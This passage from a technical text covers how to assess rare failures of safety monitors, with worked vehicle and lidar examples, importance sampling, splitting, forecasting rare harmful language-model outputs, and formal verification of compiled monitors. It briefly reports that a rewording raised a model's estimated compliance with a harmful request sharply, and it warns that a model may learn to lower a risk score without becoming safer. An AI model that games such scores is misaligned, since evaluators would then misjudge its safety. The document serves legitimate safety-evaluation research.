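Before any testing, the uniform prior gives the monitor only a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting its limit, which looks cautious. But it also treats a miss rate between 50% and 51% as just as likely as one between 0% and 1%. Few assessors believe that, and the choice of prior affects the answer. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate with the prior that fits those beliefs and is least favourable to the claim.

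*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) sets out the basic form. In the vehicle example, suppose the developers aimed for a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, and the assessor has enough evidence about their work to be 50% confident that they achieved it. The assessor has no other beliefs about the miss rate. The claim to test is still that the monitor misses no more than 1 in 1,000.

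The worst prior must place 50% of its probability on miss rates of 1 in 10,000 or lower. It places all of this at exactly 1 in 10,000, because a monitor with a lower miss rate would be more likely to pass the tests, and passing would raise confidence faster. The other 50% can go anywhere above 1 in 10,000. The worst place is just above 1 in 1,000, because among the miss rates that make the claim false, this gives the monitor the best chance of passing.

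Only two miss rates remain, and each success is slightly more likely under the lower one, by a factor of 0.9999 ÷ 0.999. The odds in favor of the lower rate start at 1 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes 3,270 successes. An assessor who started with 90% confidence in the developers would need only 830, and one who started with 10% would need 5,710. Good evidence about how developers built a monitor can therefore replace a lot of testing, but only if the assessor can justify that initial 90% confidence.

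Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much the uniform prior contributes to a result. Their claim was that a system has a 99.01% chance of handling its next 46 demands without a failure. They kept only three facts from the uniform prior:

- a probability of one in a million that the failure rate is below one in a million
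- a probability of almost 1 in 10,000 that it lies between there and 1 in 10,000
- the remaining 99.99% for anything higher.

They then looked for the least favourable prior that fits these facts. The total number of test demands, including failures, came out as follows.

| Failures in testing | Uniform prior | Conservative prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

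When testing reveals no failures, the conservative prior requires ten times as many tests as the uniform prior. Putting 46,861 back into the formula shows why. The worst prior places nearly all its probability on a failure rate of about 1 in 4,200. A system with that failure rate has a 98.9% chance of handling 46 demands, only just short of the claim, and can pass thousands of tests. The uniform prior spreads its probability over much higher failure rates, which a few hundred successful tests rule out.

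An assessor shouldn't treat 46,861 as the right number of tests to require for the claim. The three facts describe someone who thinks the system is extremely unlikely to be good, and few people with that belief would start a long test campaign. The number also depends on where the assessor draws the dividing lines. When Salako and Muhammad moved the upper line from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the required number of tests fell to 40,440 with no failures but rose to 62,567 with one.

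If too few beliefs are stated, one failure can leave no confidence in the claim. In the vehicle example, the worst prior would move its favourable 50% from a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 to zero. The single miss would rule out a rate of zero, so confidence in the claim would be zero however many successes followed. Salako and Muhammad avoid this with the dividing line at one in a million, which keeps some probability on monitors that are very good but not perfect. They also show that if the upper dividing line is too high, no amount of testing can make up for one failure. For the 46-demand claim, the limit is about 1 in 4,600.

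### Tests that repeat each other

All of these calculations assume that one test result does not make another more likely. But sending the same dummy across the same track in the same weather 2,995 times is closer to running one test than 2,995. The same applies to a recording in which the lidar takes ten readings a second of a single pedestrian. Real failures also tend to cluster, because the conditions that cause them, such as storms, can persist.

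*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models dependence between tests using the failure rate and the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If a failure always follows a failure, every test has the same result as the first, so a monitor that misses 1 demand in 1,000 would have a 99.9% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

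In a hypothetical example, three assessors want to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the target for a hardwired backup to Sizewell B's software protection system. Before testing, they are between 60% and 83% confident that the system meets it. Each sees a 5% chance that test results cluster and a 5% chance that they tend to alternate. If the assessors assumed independence, every success would bring them closer to certainty. Because of their small doubts about independence, their conservative confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero, even though the system never fails.

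The reason is that even a system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail now and then in a million independent tests, while a bad system whose test results all repeat each other could easily show no failures. After a very long run of successes, a bad system with repeating results fits the evidence better. Salako and Zhao mention two ordinary causes of such repetition, tests that are too easy and a faulty judge that misses failures. Doubts about alternating results made no visible difference. They also report preliminary results in which assuming some chance that the software has no faults at all brought the conservative confidence much closer to the usual figure.

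In their paper on possibly correlated tests, Salako and Zhao extend the model to systems that fail during testing. They find that each further failure requires much more testing, and that some systems warrant more confidence after a few failures than after none. They also find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence shouldn't do operational testing, because good results will eventually lower that confidence further.

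For each test, the crew testing the vehicle should draw new values for the pedestrian's size, speed and direction, the light, the weather and the road surface. If the crew can set up only 50 combinations, repeating each one 60 times does not produce 3,000 independent demands.

### What makes a test count

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper partly because developers were inferring a safety level from the total hours of trouble-free operation. They argue that this inference usually fails because the conditions the formulas require do not hold.

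The tests have to come from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test distribution must be identical to it, not just similar. They give the example of software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. The supplier's records leave this mode out because it isn't part of normal use. If a customer's system occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail, even though the inputs match the records in every other respect.

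Suppose the crew's tests leave out 1 in 1,000 of the demands that occur on the road, perhaps people lying down, and the monitor misses every one of these. These misses alone bring the overall miss rate to 1 in 1,000, which is the entire limit. Even if the crew has shown a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for all other demands, the assessor can claim only about 2 in 1,000 overall.

Testers also need a reliable judge of whether the monitor did the right thing. On a test track, anyone can see whether the vehicle hit the dummy. With recorded data, somebody has to decide when the vehicle should have braked. If the judge notices only half of the misses, then 2,995 tests with no recorded miss support an upper bound of 2 in 1,000 on the miss rate, and the testers need 5,990 such tests to support the original bound of 1 in 1,000. The judge also must not rely on the property that the monitor checks.

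The monitor's chance of failure must not change during the tests, and its memory of one demand must not affect how it handles the next. Many monitors keep some memory, for example to track how fast an obstacle is approaching. Ladkin and Littlewood show that testers can treat the whole series of readings since the last reset as a single input if the software returns to a known state between demands. The vehicle's monitor would have to clear its tracking data after each approach, or testers would have to identify and exclude the runs in which it didn't.

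Finally, the environment may matter in ways nobody recorded. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developers had deliberately avoided using GPS and assured the assessors that the software did not depend on it. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

### The limits of testing

In 1993 two papers argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish the very low failure rates that aircraft need. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

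Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could shorten testing by fixing faults as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, removing six faults from a program reduced its failure probability from about 98% per input to less than 0.1%. Even on the optimistic assumption that this trend would continue, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

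Another possibility is to run several separately written versions and let them vote. Two versions that each fail once in a million inputs would hardly ever fail together if their failures were independent. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that collecting direct evidence of rare joint failures takes as long as collecting direct evidence about the whole system. If joint failures occurred once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely show none.

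In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion about fault-fixing trends, testing, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They accepted that combining these would support stronger claims, but not strong enough ones. Prior beliefs don't easily justify strong enough claims either. Under a uniform prior, a system that has handled *n* demands without a failure has only about an even chance of handling the next *n* without one.

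According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, even though it recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

The argument does not apply to a monitor whose own target is modest. Thousands of staged demands are enough to establish a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, and tens of thousands are enough for 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing against their ten-hour requirement takes 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 32 years for one that receives an input an hour, and 16 days for one that receives an input a month. They did not consider such systems further because real-time software seldom works that way, and they warned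 that judging each answer often takes longer than producing it. But a monitor that faces a demand once in 1,000 hours comes close to their exception, if testers can count each demand as one input.

Their point about joint failures still applies. An operator could meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour with a controller that creates a hazard every 100,000 hours and a monitor that misses 1 in 10,000 hazards. Testing could establish each number, with about 300,000 hours for the controller and 30,000 demands for the monitor. But the monitor's miss rate has to hold for the hazards that this controller creates, and there would be very few of those to study.

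Other approaches use evidence from outside the test. Salako and Muhammad agree that Bayesian methods can help, but warn that at very low failure rates the assessor's prior beliefs will strongly influence the result. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* derives an upper limit for a whole system from failure-free tests of its components, for cases where the full system isn't available long enough to test fully. Simulations designed to find rare failures can also reduce the number of runs needed.

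Ray and Thakkar combine sampling with proof. Sampling alone takes about 3 billion runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence. One of their examples is a small monitor program whose first branch handles 99.43% of all inputs. An automated solver can prove that branch correct, so testers only have to sample the other 0.57%, which takes about 17 million runs for the same target. At a tenth of a second each, that cuts the time from nine and a half years to 20 days. The calculation relies on knowing how often each input occurs, which may be reasonable for a program with one number as its input, but nobody has such a distribution for pedestrians.

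## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests

About 3,000 staged demands are enough for the vehicle's monitor, but far too few for a monitor with a limit of 1 in 100,000 or for showing that one particular cause of misses is negligible. Even in a simulator, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million ordinary runs, because testers need to see about 100 failures.

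Testers can use fewer runs if they make failures more common in the simulator and then correct the estimated failure rate accordingly. They can also measure how close each run came to failure and extrapolate from those measurements to the failure rate.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the error in the lidar's distance readings follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm. In one kind of approach, the monitor brakes too late if the lidar overstates the distance by more than 47.5 cm. An error that large is more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, so it happens in about one in a million such approaches.

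In *importance sampling*, testers draw the error from a different distribution, the *proposal*, which produces more failures. Here they could use a bell curve of the same width centred on 47.5 cm, so that about half of the runs end in a miss. Each miss then counts as only a small fraction of a miss. If *p*(*x*) is the probability density of an error *x* in reality and *q*(*x*) is its density under the proposal, the weight of a run is the likelihood ratio *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*), and the estimate from *N* runs is

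estimated probability = (sum of *w*(*x*) over the runs that end in a miss) ÷ *N*.

An error of 47.5 cm gets a weight of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and an error of 52.5 cm, which is rarer in reality, gets 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The estimates average out to the true probability over many repetitions, as long as the proposal can produce every error that leads to a miss.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of this estimate into two parts:

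variance = (*μ*² ÷ *N*) × [(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* + *χ*² ÷ *r*].

Here *μ* is the true probability and *r* is the share of runs that end in failure under the proposal. The quantity *χ*² measures how unevenly the proposal covers the failures, and is zero if the proposal makes every failure more likely by the same factor. For the lidar, *r* is 0.5 and *χ*² is about 2.2, so the bracket is about 5.4. With 3,000 runs, the standard error is 4.2% of the true probability. Ordinary sampling would need about 550 million runs to reach the same standard error.

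Yang and colleagues applied the method to two small language models to estimate the probability that random sampling from a fixed prompt produces a particular output. They used a copy of the model as the proposal, with its weights adjusted to make that output more likely. They tested the method on events whose true probability they could calculate separately, such as the appearance of a given word. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it needed on average less than 1/800 of the computation of ordinary sampling. The estimates were still coarse, and with 128 samples each on the smaller model, one in 20 was typically wrong by more than a factor of 16.

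### A failure region that the proposal misses

Suppose the monitor's software also discards any reading that is more than 45 cm too short, because its designers took such readings for glitches, and the monitor then brakes too late. Such readings have a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, which raises the true probability of a miss to 4.4 × 10⁻⁶. The proposal centred on +47.5 cm produces one about once in 10²⁰ runs. Testers who do 3,000 runs will report a probability of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 4%, though the true value is more than four times as high. The method is still unbiased in theory, because that one run in 10²⁰ would count as about 10¹⁴ misses.

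The usual diagnostic would not warn them. The *effective sample size* is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights),

and it estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative. A low value means that a few samples dominate the result. Among the 1,500 or so misses in the lidar example it is about 470, which is respectable. But it is also about 470 when the proposal has overlooked three-quarters of the failure probability, because the formula uses only the runs that took place. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about their own method. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers doesn't help either, since every repetition would again give about 10⁻⁶.

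Testers have a better chance of finding the second region if they sample from several proposal distributions at once. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a way to adjust such a mixture automatically, and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵. Ordinary sampling is also a useful check if testers can run enough samples. In this example, a million ordinary runs would contain four or five misses on average, instead of the one or so expected from the estimate.

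Sometimes the search finds no failures, so the estimate is zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared ways to estimate how often a small language model would produce a given word over random inputs, and importance sampling did best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark and found that the importance samplers often estimated zero for the rarest words. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton had adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which an assessor cannot do when a monitor's true miss rate is unknown.

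### Multilevel splitting

Another approach is to break a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. A vehicle that hits a pedestrian must first come within 4 metres, then within 3, and so on. The probability of a collision is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

P(collision) = P(within 4 m) × P(within 3 m, given within 4 m) × … × P(contact, given within 0.5 m).

Testers start 1,000 simulated approaches and save the state of each run that comes within 4 metres. They then start 1,000 new runs from those saved states, with fresh random noise and pedestrian movements, and count how many come within 3 metres. With invented figures, the whole calculation might look like this:

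| Smallest gap | Runs that reach it, out of 1,000 | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 120 | 0.12 |
| 3 m | 90 | 0.011 |
| 2 m | 100 | 0.0011 |
| 1 m | 80 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 m | 110 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Contact | 105 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

These 6,000 runs give a standard error of about 23% if the runs are independent. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million runs to match that. In practice the error is larger, because all the later runs descend from the 120 that passed the first level, and by the end many may share a single ancestor. Testers should repeat the whole procedure several times and estimate the error from the spread of the results.

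*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) applies splitting to communication network failures and reports that it works better than ordinary sampling, for the same amount of computation, when the failure probability is about 1 in 1,000 or lower. If a simulator has no randomness after the start of a run, testers can use subset simulation, in which they copy the starting conditions that came closest to failure, change them slightly at random, and keep the changes that still reach the current level.

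Splitting can also overlook a cause of failure. Suppose the lidar never detects the pedestrian in 1 of every 100,000 approaches, and these approaches always end in a collision. The true probability of a collision is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. But 99% of the time, none of the 1,000 starting runs will be of this kind, and the testers will again estimate about 10⁻⁶.

Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the internal activations of their language models, using levels that measured how close the model was to choosing the target word. They compared the estimates with the true frequencies, which they knew from about 4 billion random inputs. Splitting was less biased than the best rival method, which tended to overestimate, but its estimates varied more and some were severe underestimates. They traced these underestimates to the distribution they had fitted to the activations, which did not match the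 real one in the tails. They note that an assessor who mainly wants to avoid underestimates may prefer the rival method.

Before relying on an estimate of 10⁻⁹, testers can try the same program on easier cases that direct sampling can check. *Decoding Failure Biases IBLT Count Measurements* (2026), a study of errors in a data structure, compares splitting with direct sampling in this way in 20 runs, at failure probabilities from 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻³, against criteria fixed beforehand. The largest disagreement was 2.1 standard errors, about what chance would produce. For the vehicle, testers could raise the simulated lidar noise until collisions became common, and compare the two methods there.

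### Searching for failures

Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing is a method for the second. A program chooses the disturbances in a simulation and learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with higher rewards for causing a failure and for doing so with disturbances that are likely to occur. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft.

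Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their main scenario, a cut-in puts the truck and another vehicle in the same lane, and random noise distorts the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. They compared ordinary sampling with adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far.

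| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Average log-likelihood of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2,000 | 0% | Not comparable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The 2,000 ordinary runs took 26 hours. At that speed, 100 million runs would take about 150 years, so developers have good reason to want a faster search. But the 94.6% measures how well the program learned to cause collisions and is not a failure rate. The log-likelihoods show that the program relied on far less probable noise than the diffusion method did. Only the ordinary runs support a bound on the failure rate. They produced no collisions, so the formula for failure-free tests gives an upper bound of about 1.5 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, for this scenario and this noise.

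To estimate a failure rate from a search, testers need to know how likely each disturbance is in reality. Warner and colleagues assumed a level of noise for the truck's sensors instead of measuring it. They used bell-curve noise that grows with distance, as an upper limit on what an acceptable sensor would produce, and added up the log-probabilities of the noise at each moment, which treats successive errors as independent. Assuming independence can change the estimate enormously. Suppose a collision requires the perceived position to be off by more than two standard deviations, to the same side, for ten readings in a row. The probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ if the errors are independent, but about 2% if one error persists through all ten readings, as it might with a badly aligned sensor.

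Searching for failures can still be a good first step towards estimating their rate. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) describe a method that looks for failures and then estimates their probability by importance sampling. However, the search may settle on one kind of failure. Warner and colleagues found that the collisions produced by adaptive stress testing tended to follow a single pattern, while those found by the diffusion method were more varied. A proposal built around one pattern could miss the others in the same way as the one-sided lidar proposal. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, also warn that speeding up a simulation to produce failures can make the resulting probabilities misleading.

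Testers also have to check what kind of failures they found. In four of the nine collisions from the diffusion method, the truck physically could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the driving software.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Recording only whether the monitor braked in time discards information about how close it came to failing. Suppose that in 3,000 staged tests the vehicle never hits the dummy, but it stops within 1.5 metres of it in 100 tests, within 1 metre in ten, and within half a metre in one. Each half metre closer makes such a stop ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, the vehicle will hit the dummy in about 1 test in 30,000. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many observations, explains when such a pattern is likely to hold.

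Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this approach to predict a language model's worst answers in a large deployment from a much smaller test. For each query, they calculated the probability *p* that the model would give a specific harmful answer, and converted it into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. For example, if the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. Extending the line gives 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000.

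They tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The deployment queries always came from the same source as the test queries, so these results don't cover users who change their behaviour.

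The probability of one exact sentence is also a poor estimate of the probability of any harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of any harmful answer by importance sampling, drawing samples from a version of the model that they had steered towards harmful answers. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could greatly change the estimate. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would comply was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, and a rewording raised it to 0.28. Their reference figures came from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm a probability as low as 10⁻⁷.

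Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. This test was fairly easy because they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the remaining 70% had close variants in the 30%.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found larger problems with the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast for 2,050, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

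Their analysis traces the error to three sources. The highest scores in a small sample are noisy, which usually makes the forecast too high. The tail may also be curved, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The deployment may also contain a rare kind of input that the sample lacks, such as a person lying in the road, which makes the forecast too low. If such cases make up 1 in 10,000 demands and the monitor always misses them, a random sample of 3,000 demands has a 74% chance of containing none. The true miss rate would then be 1 in 7,500, four times the forecast of 1 in 30,000, and the distances at which the vehicle stopped for upright people could not be used to predict these misses.

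Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, a light version of this training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 sets of prompts. They caution that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so they suggest checking it with measurements not used in training.

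### When the simulator is wrong

Importance sampling and splitting estimate how often a failure occurs in the simulator. In the lidar example, if the real errors have a standard deviation of 12 cm instead of 10 cm, the probability of overstating the distance by more than 47.5 cm rises from 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. This 20% increase in the noise multiplies the probability by 37, but the reported standard error remains 4%. If reflections from a wet road cause a large error in 1 approach in 100,000, these errors alone would be ten times as frequent as the failures in the simulator.

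*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Tests in a simulator that is too benign miss real failures, while simulator artefacts cause failures that never occur on the road. Most of the studies tried to reduce the differences, but only 61 reported measurements of more than one of the following: sensor readings, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that even measuring several of these does not establish which differences change test results. Warner and colleagues did not explore this question for their truck.

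Adding real components to a test solves some of these problems. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares pure simulation, a real vehicle in a simulated world, real sensor data with virtual obstacles inserted, and fully real driving. Pure simulation understated how much real runs vary because its vehicle dynamics were too ideal. Using a real vehicle in a simulated world made the movement more realistic but did not remove the limits of simulated perception. Inserting virtual obstacles into real sensor data gave the most faithful perception.

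Testers can't check a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ directly against field data, but they can check some of the assumptions behind it. A few hundred measured lidar errors are enough to distinguish a standard deviation of 10 cm from one of 12 cm. That sample is too small to show whether the errors still follow a normal distribution beyond 4.75 standard deviations, where only about one reading in a million would fall.

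Splitting makes such checks easier because it predicts a frequency for each level. If the crew stages the simulated approaches 3,000 times on a test track, the vehicle should come within 4 metres about 360 times, within 3 metres about 32 times and within 2 metres about three times. If it comes within 3 metres 60 times, the simulator is already wrong at a distance well short of contact. If the counts agree, the track tests support a frequency of roughly 1 in 900 for coming within 2 metres. The chance that an approach within 2 metres ends in contact, about 1 in 1,100, still comes from the simulator alone.

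## Proving that a monitor implements its specification

Sampling covers only some of the inputs that a monitor can receive, even when testers steer it towards failures. A mathematical proof can cover all of them, provided that somebody has written down exactly what the monitor must do. For the vehicle's monitor, the specification could be to brake whenever an obstacle in its path is closer than

0.2*v* + *v*² ÷ 10

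metres, where *v* is the speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, this gives the 12 metres of the earlier example.

### The right rule and the right code

To *verify* the monitor, engineers show that its code computes this rule. To *validate* it, they show that the rule protects people.

Suppose a programmer stores *v*² in a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255. The code works for whole-number speeds up to 15 metres per second. At 16, the square wraps round to 0, and the monitor brakes at 3.2 metres instead of 28.8. Testers who drove only on slow streets might never notice the error, but an attempt to prove the code correct would fail, because the proof has to cover every speed.

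A proof that the code implements the rule would not reveal hazards that the rule leaves out. If the rule does not cover a child on the pavement, code that ignores the child still implements the rule correctly.

Provers can still help a little with validation. Designers can write simpler statements that they are more certain of, such as that a higher speed never makes the monitor brake later, and prove that these follow from the specification. Copilot, NASA's language for writing monitors, supports proofs of this kind. Trying to verify code can also expose mistakes in the specification. In *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (2020), Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues tried their tools on specifications from the literature, and each time they either proved the monitor correct or found an error in the specification.

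### Three routes to verified code

Developers can write the monitor by hand, state formally what each function must do, and use a prover to check the code against those statements. This works well for small monitors. Finkbeiner and colleagues point out that a simple rule about the order of events translates into a machine with a fixed number of states, which is not difficult to program correctly. Richer specifications are harder to program by hand, and every change to them requires more proof work.

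A verified compiler needs only one proof, which shows that the compiler's output behaves like its input for every valid specification. Vélus, a compiler for the stream language Lustre, has such a proof down to assembly code. It builds on CompCert, a verified C compiler. Scott and colleagues ruled out a comparable project for Copilot because verified compilers have tended to take several people several years.

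The tool CopilotVerifier avoids the work of verifying the compiler by checking each monitor that the compiler produces, an approach called *translation validation*. It took just under a year to build and has only 1,854 lines of its own code because it relies on existing libraries. But developers must repeat the check for every monitor, and the check sometimes fails on a correct one.

### How CopilotVerifier checks a thermostat

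Scott and colleagues explain the method with a thermostat. Its Copilot specification computes with *streams*, which are endless sequences with one value per time step. The thermostat reads the temperature as a byte, converts it to a value between −50 and 100 °C, and averages five values. At the start, when there are no earlier readings, it uses five values of 19.5 °C in their place. It calls one function to turn the heating on if the average is below 18 °C, and another to turn it off if the average is above 21 °C.

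A C program cannot store an endless sequence, so the compiled monitor keeps five values in a *ring buffer*, an array with a marker at the oldest value. At each step the program checks the average, overwrites the oldest value with the new reading, and moves the marker to the next slot. After the last slot, the marker returns to the first. If the first two readings are 38.2 °C and 5.9 °C, the program runs as follows.

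| Step | Average | Response | New reading | Buffer after the step | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 | None | 38.2 | 38.2, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | Slot 1 |
| 2 | 23.2 | Heating off | 5.9 | 38.2, 5.9, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | Slot 2 |
| 3 | 20.5 | None | … | … | Slot 3 |

To compare the two programs, CopilotVerifier uses a relation between their states. At time step *n*, for each *i* from 0 to 4,

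stream value at *n* + *i* = buffer slot (marker + *i*) mod 5,

where the slots are numbered from 0. After step 2, the marker is at slot 2. Reading round the buffer from there gives 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 38.2 and 5.9, which are the stream's five current values in order.

The proof has two parts. For the first state, the verifier shows that all five slots match the stream, which takes five small proofs, or *goals*. For the step, it lets the five values be anything at all, assumes that the relation holds, advances both programs once, and shows that the relation holds again. This takes 44 goals:

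- Ten establish that the stream and buffer values match.
- Thirty establish that the C program never reads or writes outside the buffer.
- Two establish that each heating function runs exactly when the specification requires it.
- Two establish that these functions receive the right average.

The programs start in matching states and every step preserves the match, so they agree for as long as they run. The automated tools cannot do this final proof by induction, so Scott and colleagues do it themselves and use the tools only to prove the individual goals.

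The verifier passes each goal to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or shows that none exist. To prove that two results are always equal, the verifier uses the solver to show that no values make them differ. This proof fails for the mistranslated sign function, for example, because the value 0 makes the results differ.

Some goals require proof that the monitor never performs an operation that C leaves undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. A monitor that adds 1 to a 32-bit reading will fail verification unless its developer declares that the reading never reaches the maximum of 2,147,483,647. The verifier then assumes this, and somebody has to make sure that it is true on the aircraft.

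The step proof can also fail for a correct monitor because it starts from arbitrary values. In one example, a monitor picks an item from a two-item list, using an index that alternates between 1 and 0. The step proof allows the index to have any value, including 7, so the developer has to add by hand the fact that the index stays within the list.

Scott and colleagues developed the verifier on examples from Copilot's own test suite, which led them to find eight faults in the compiler. Two were memory errors, and four produced incorrect C, some of which would not compile. In the other two, an operation had different meanings in C and Copilot; one of these involved the sign of zero. Scott and colleagues think random testing could have caught some of these faults, but probably not some of the memory errors.

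At NASA's Langley centre, the verified monitors gave advance warning of dangerous mode changes on drones, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

### What the proof takes for granted

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything the proof assumes to be correct. CopilotVerifier's is fairly large. The verifier uses Clang, an ordinary unverified compiler, to translate the C code into a simpler language called LLVM, and then reasons about a mathematical model of LLVM. A bug in Clang, the LLVM model, the solver or the mathematical description of Copilot could make the proof wrong. The verifier also runs Clang with optimisation turned off. Developers who turn optimisation on for the flight version, or use another compiler, rely on that compiler to preserve the program's behaviour.

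The proof extends only as far as the monitor's call to the function that carries out the response. Scott and colleagues assume that this function makes no memory errors and does not change the monitor's data. In the vehicle, this function would apply the brakes, and a proof that the monitor calls it at the right time would not show that the vehicle slows down.

Another gap is floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions. Solvers handle them poorly, so by default CopilotVerifier leaves operations on them *uninterpreted*, meaning the solver assumes only that the same operation on the same inputs gives the same result. This is enough to show that two programs do the same calculations in the same order. Scott and colleagues used CopilotVerifier to verify a monitor that warns when a drone gets too close to another aircraft, and the solver proved the only nontrivial goal in less than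 a second.

The monitor calculates the time to the closest approach by dividing by the square of the relative speed, and its specification handles speeds near zero separately. If the designers had forgotten this case, the specification and the C code would both divide by zero in the same place, and the proof would still succeed. Conversely, a harmless difference can make the proof fail. If the thermostat's specification leaves the division of 150 by 255 to run time, Clang does it at compile time instead, and the solver can no longer prove that the results agree.

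### Checking the model while the system runs

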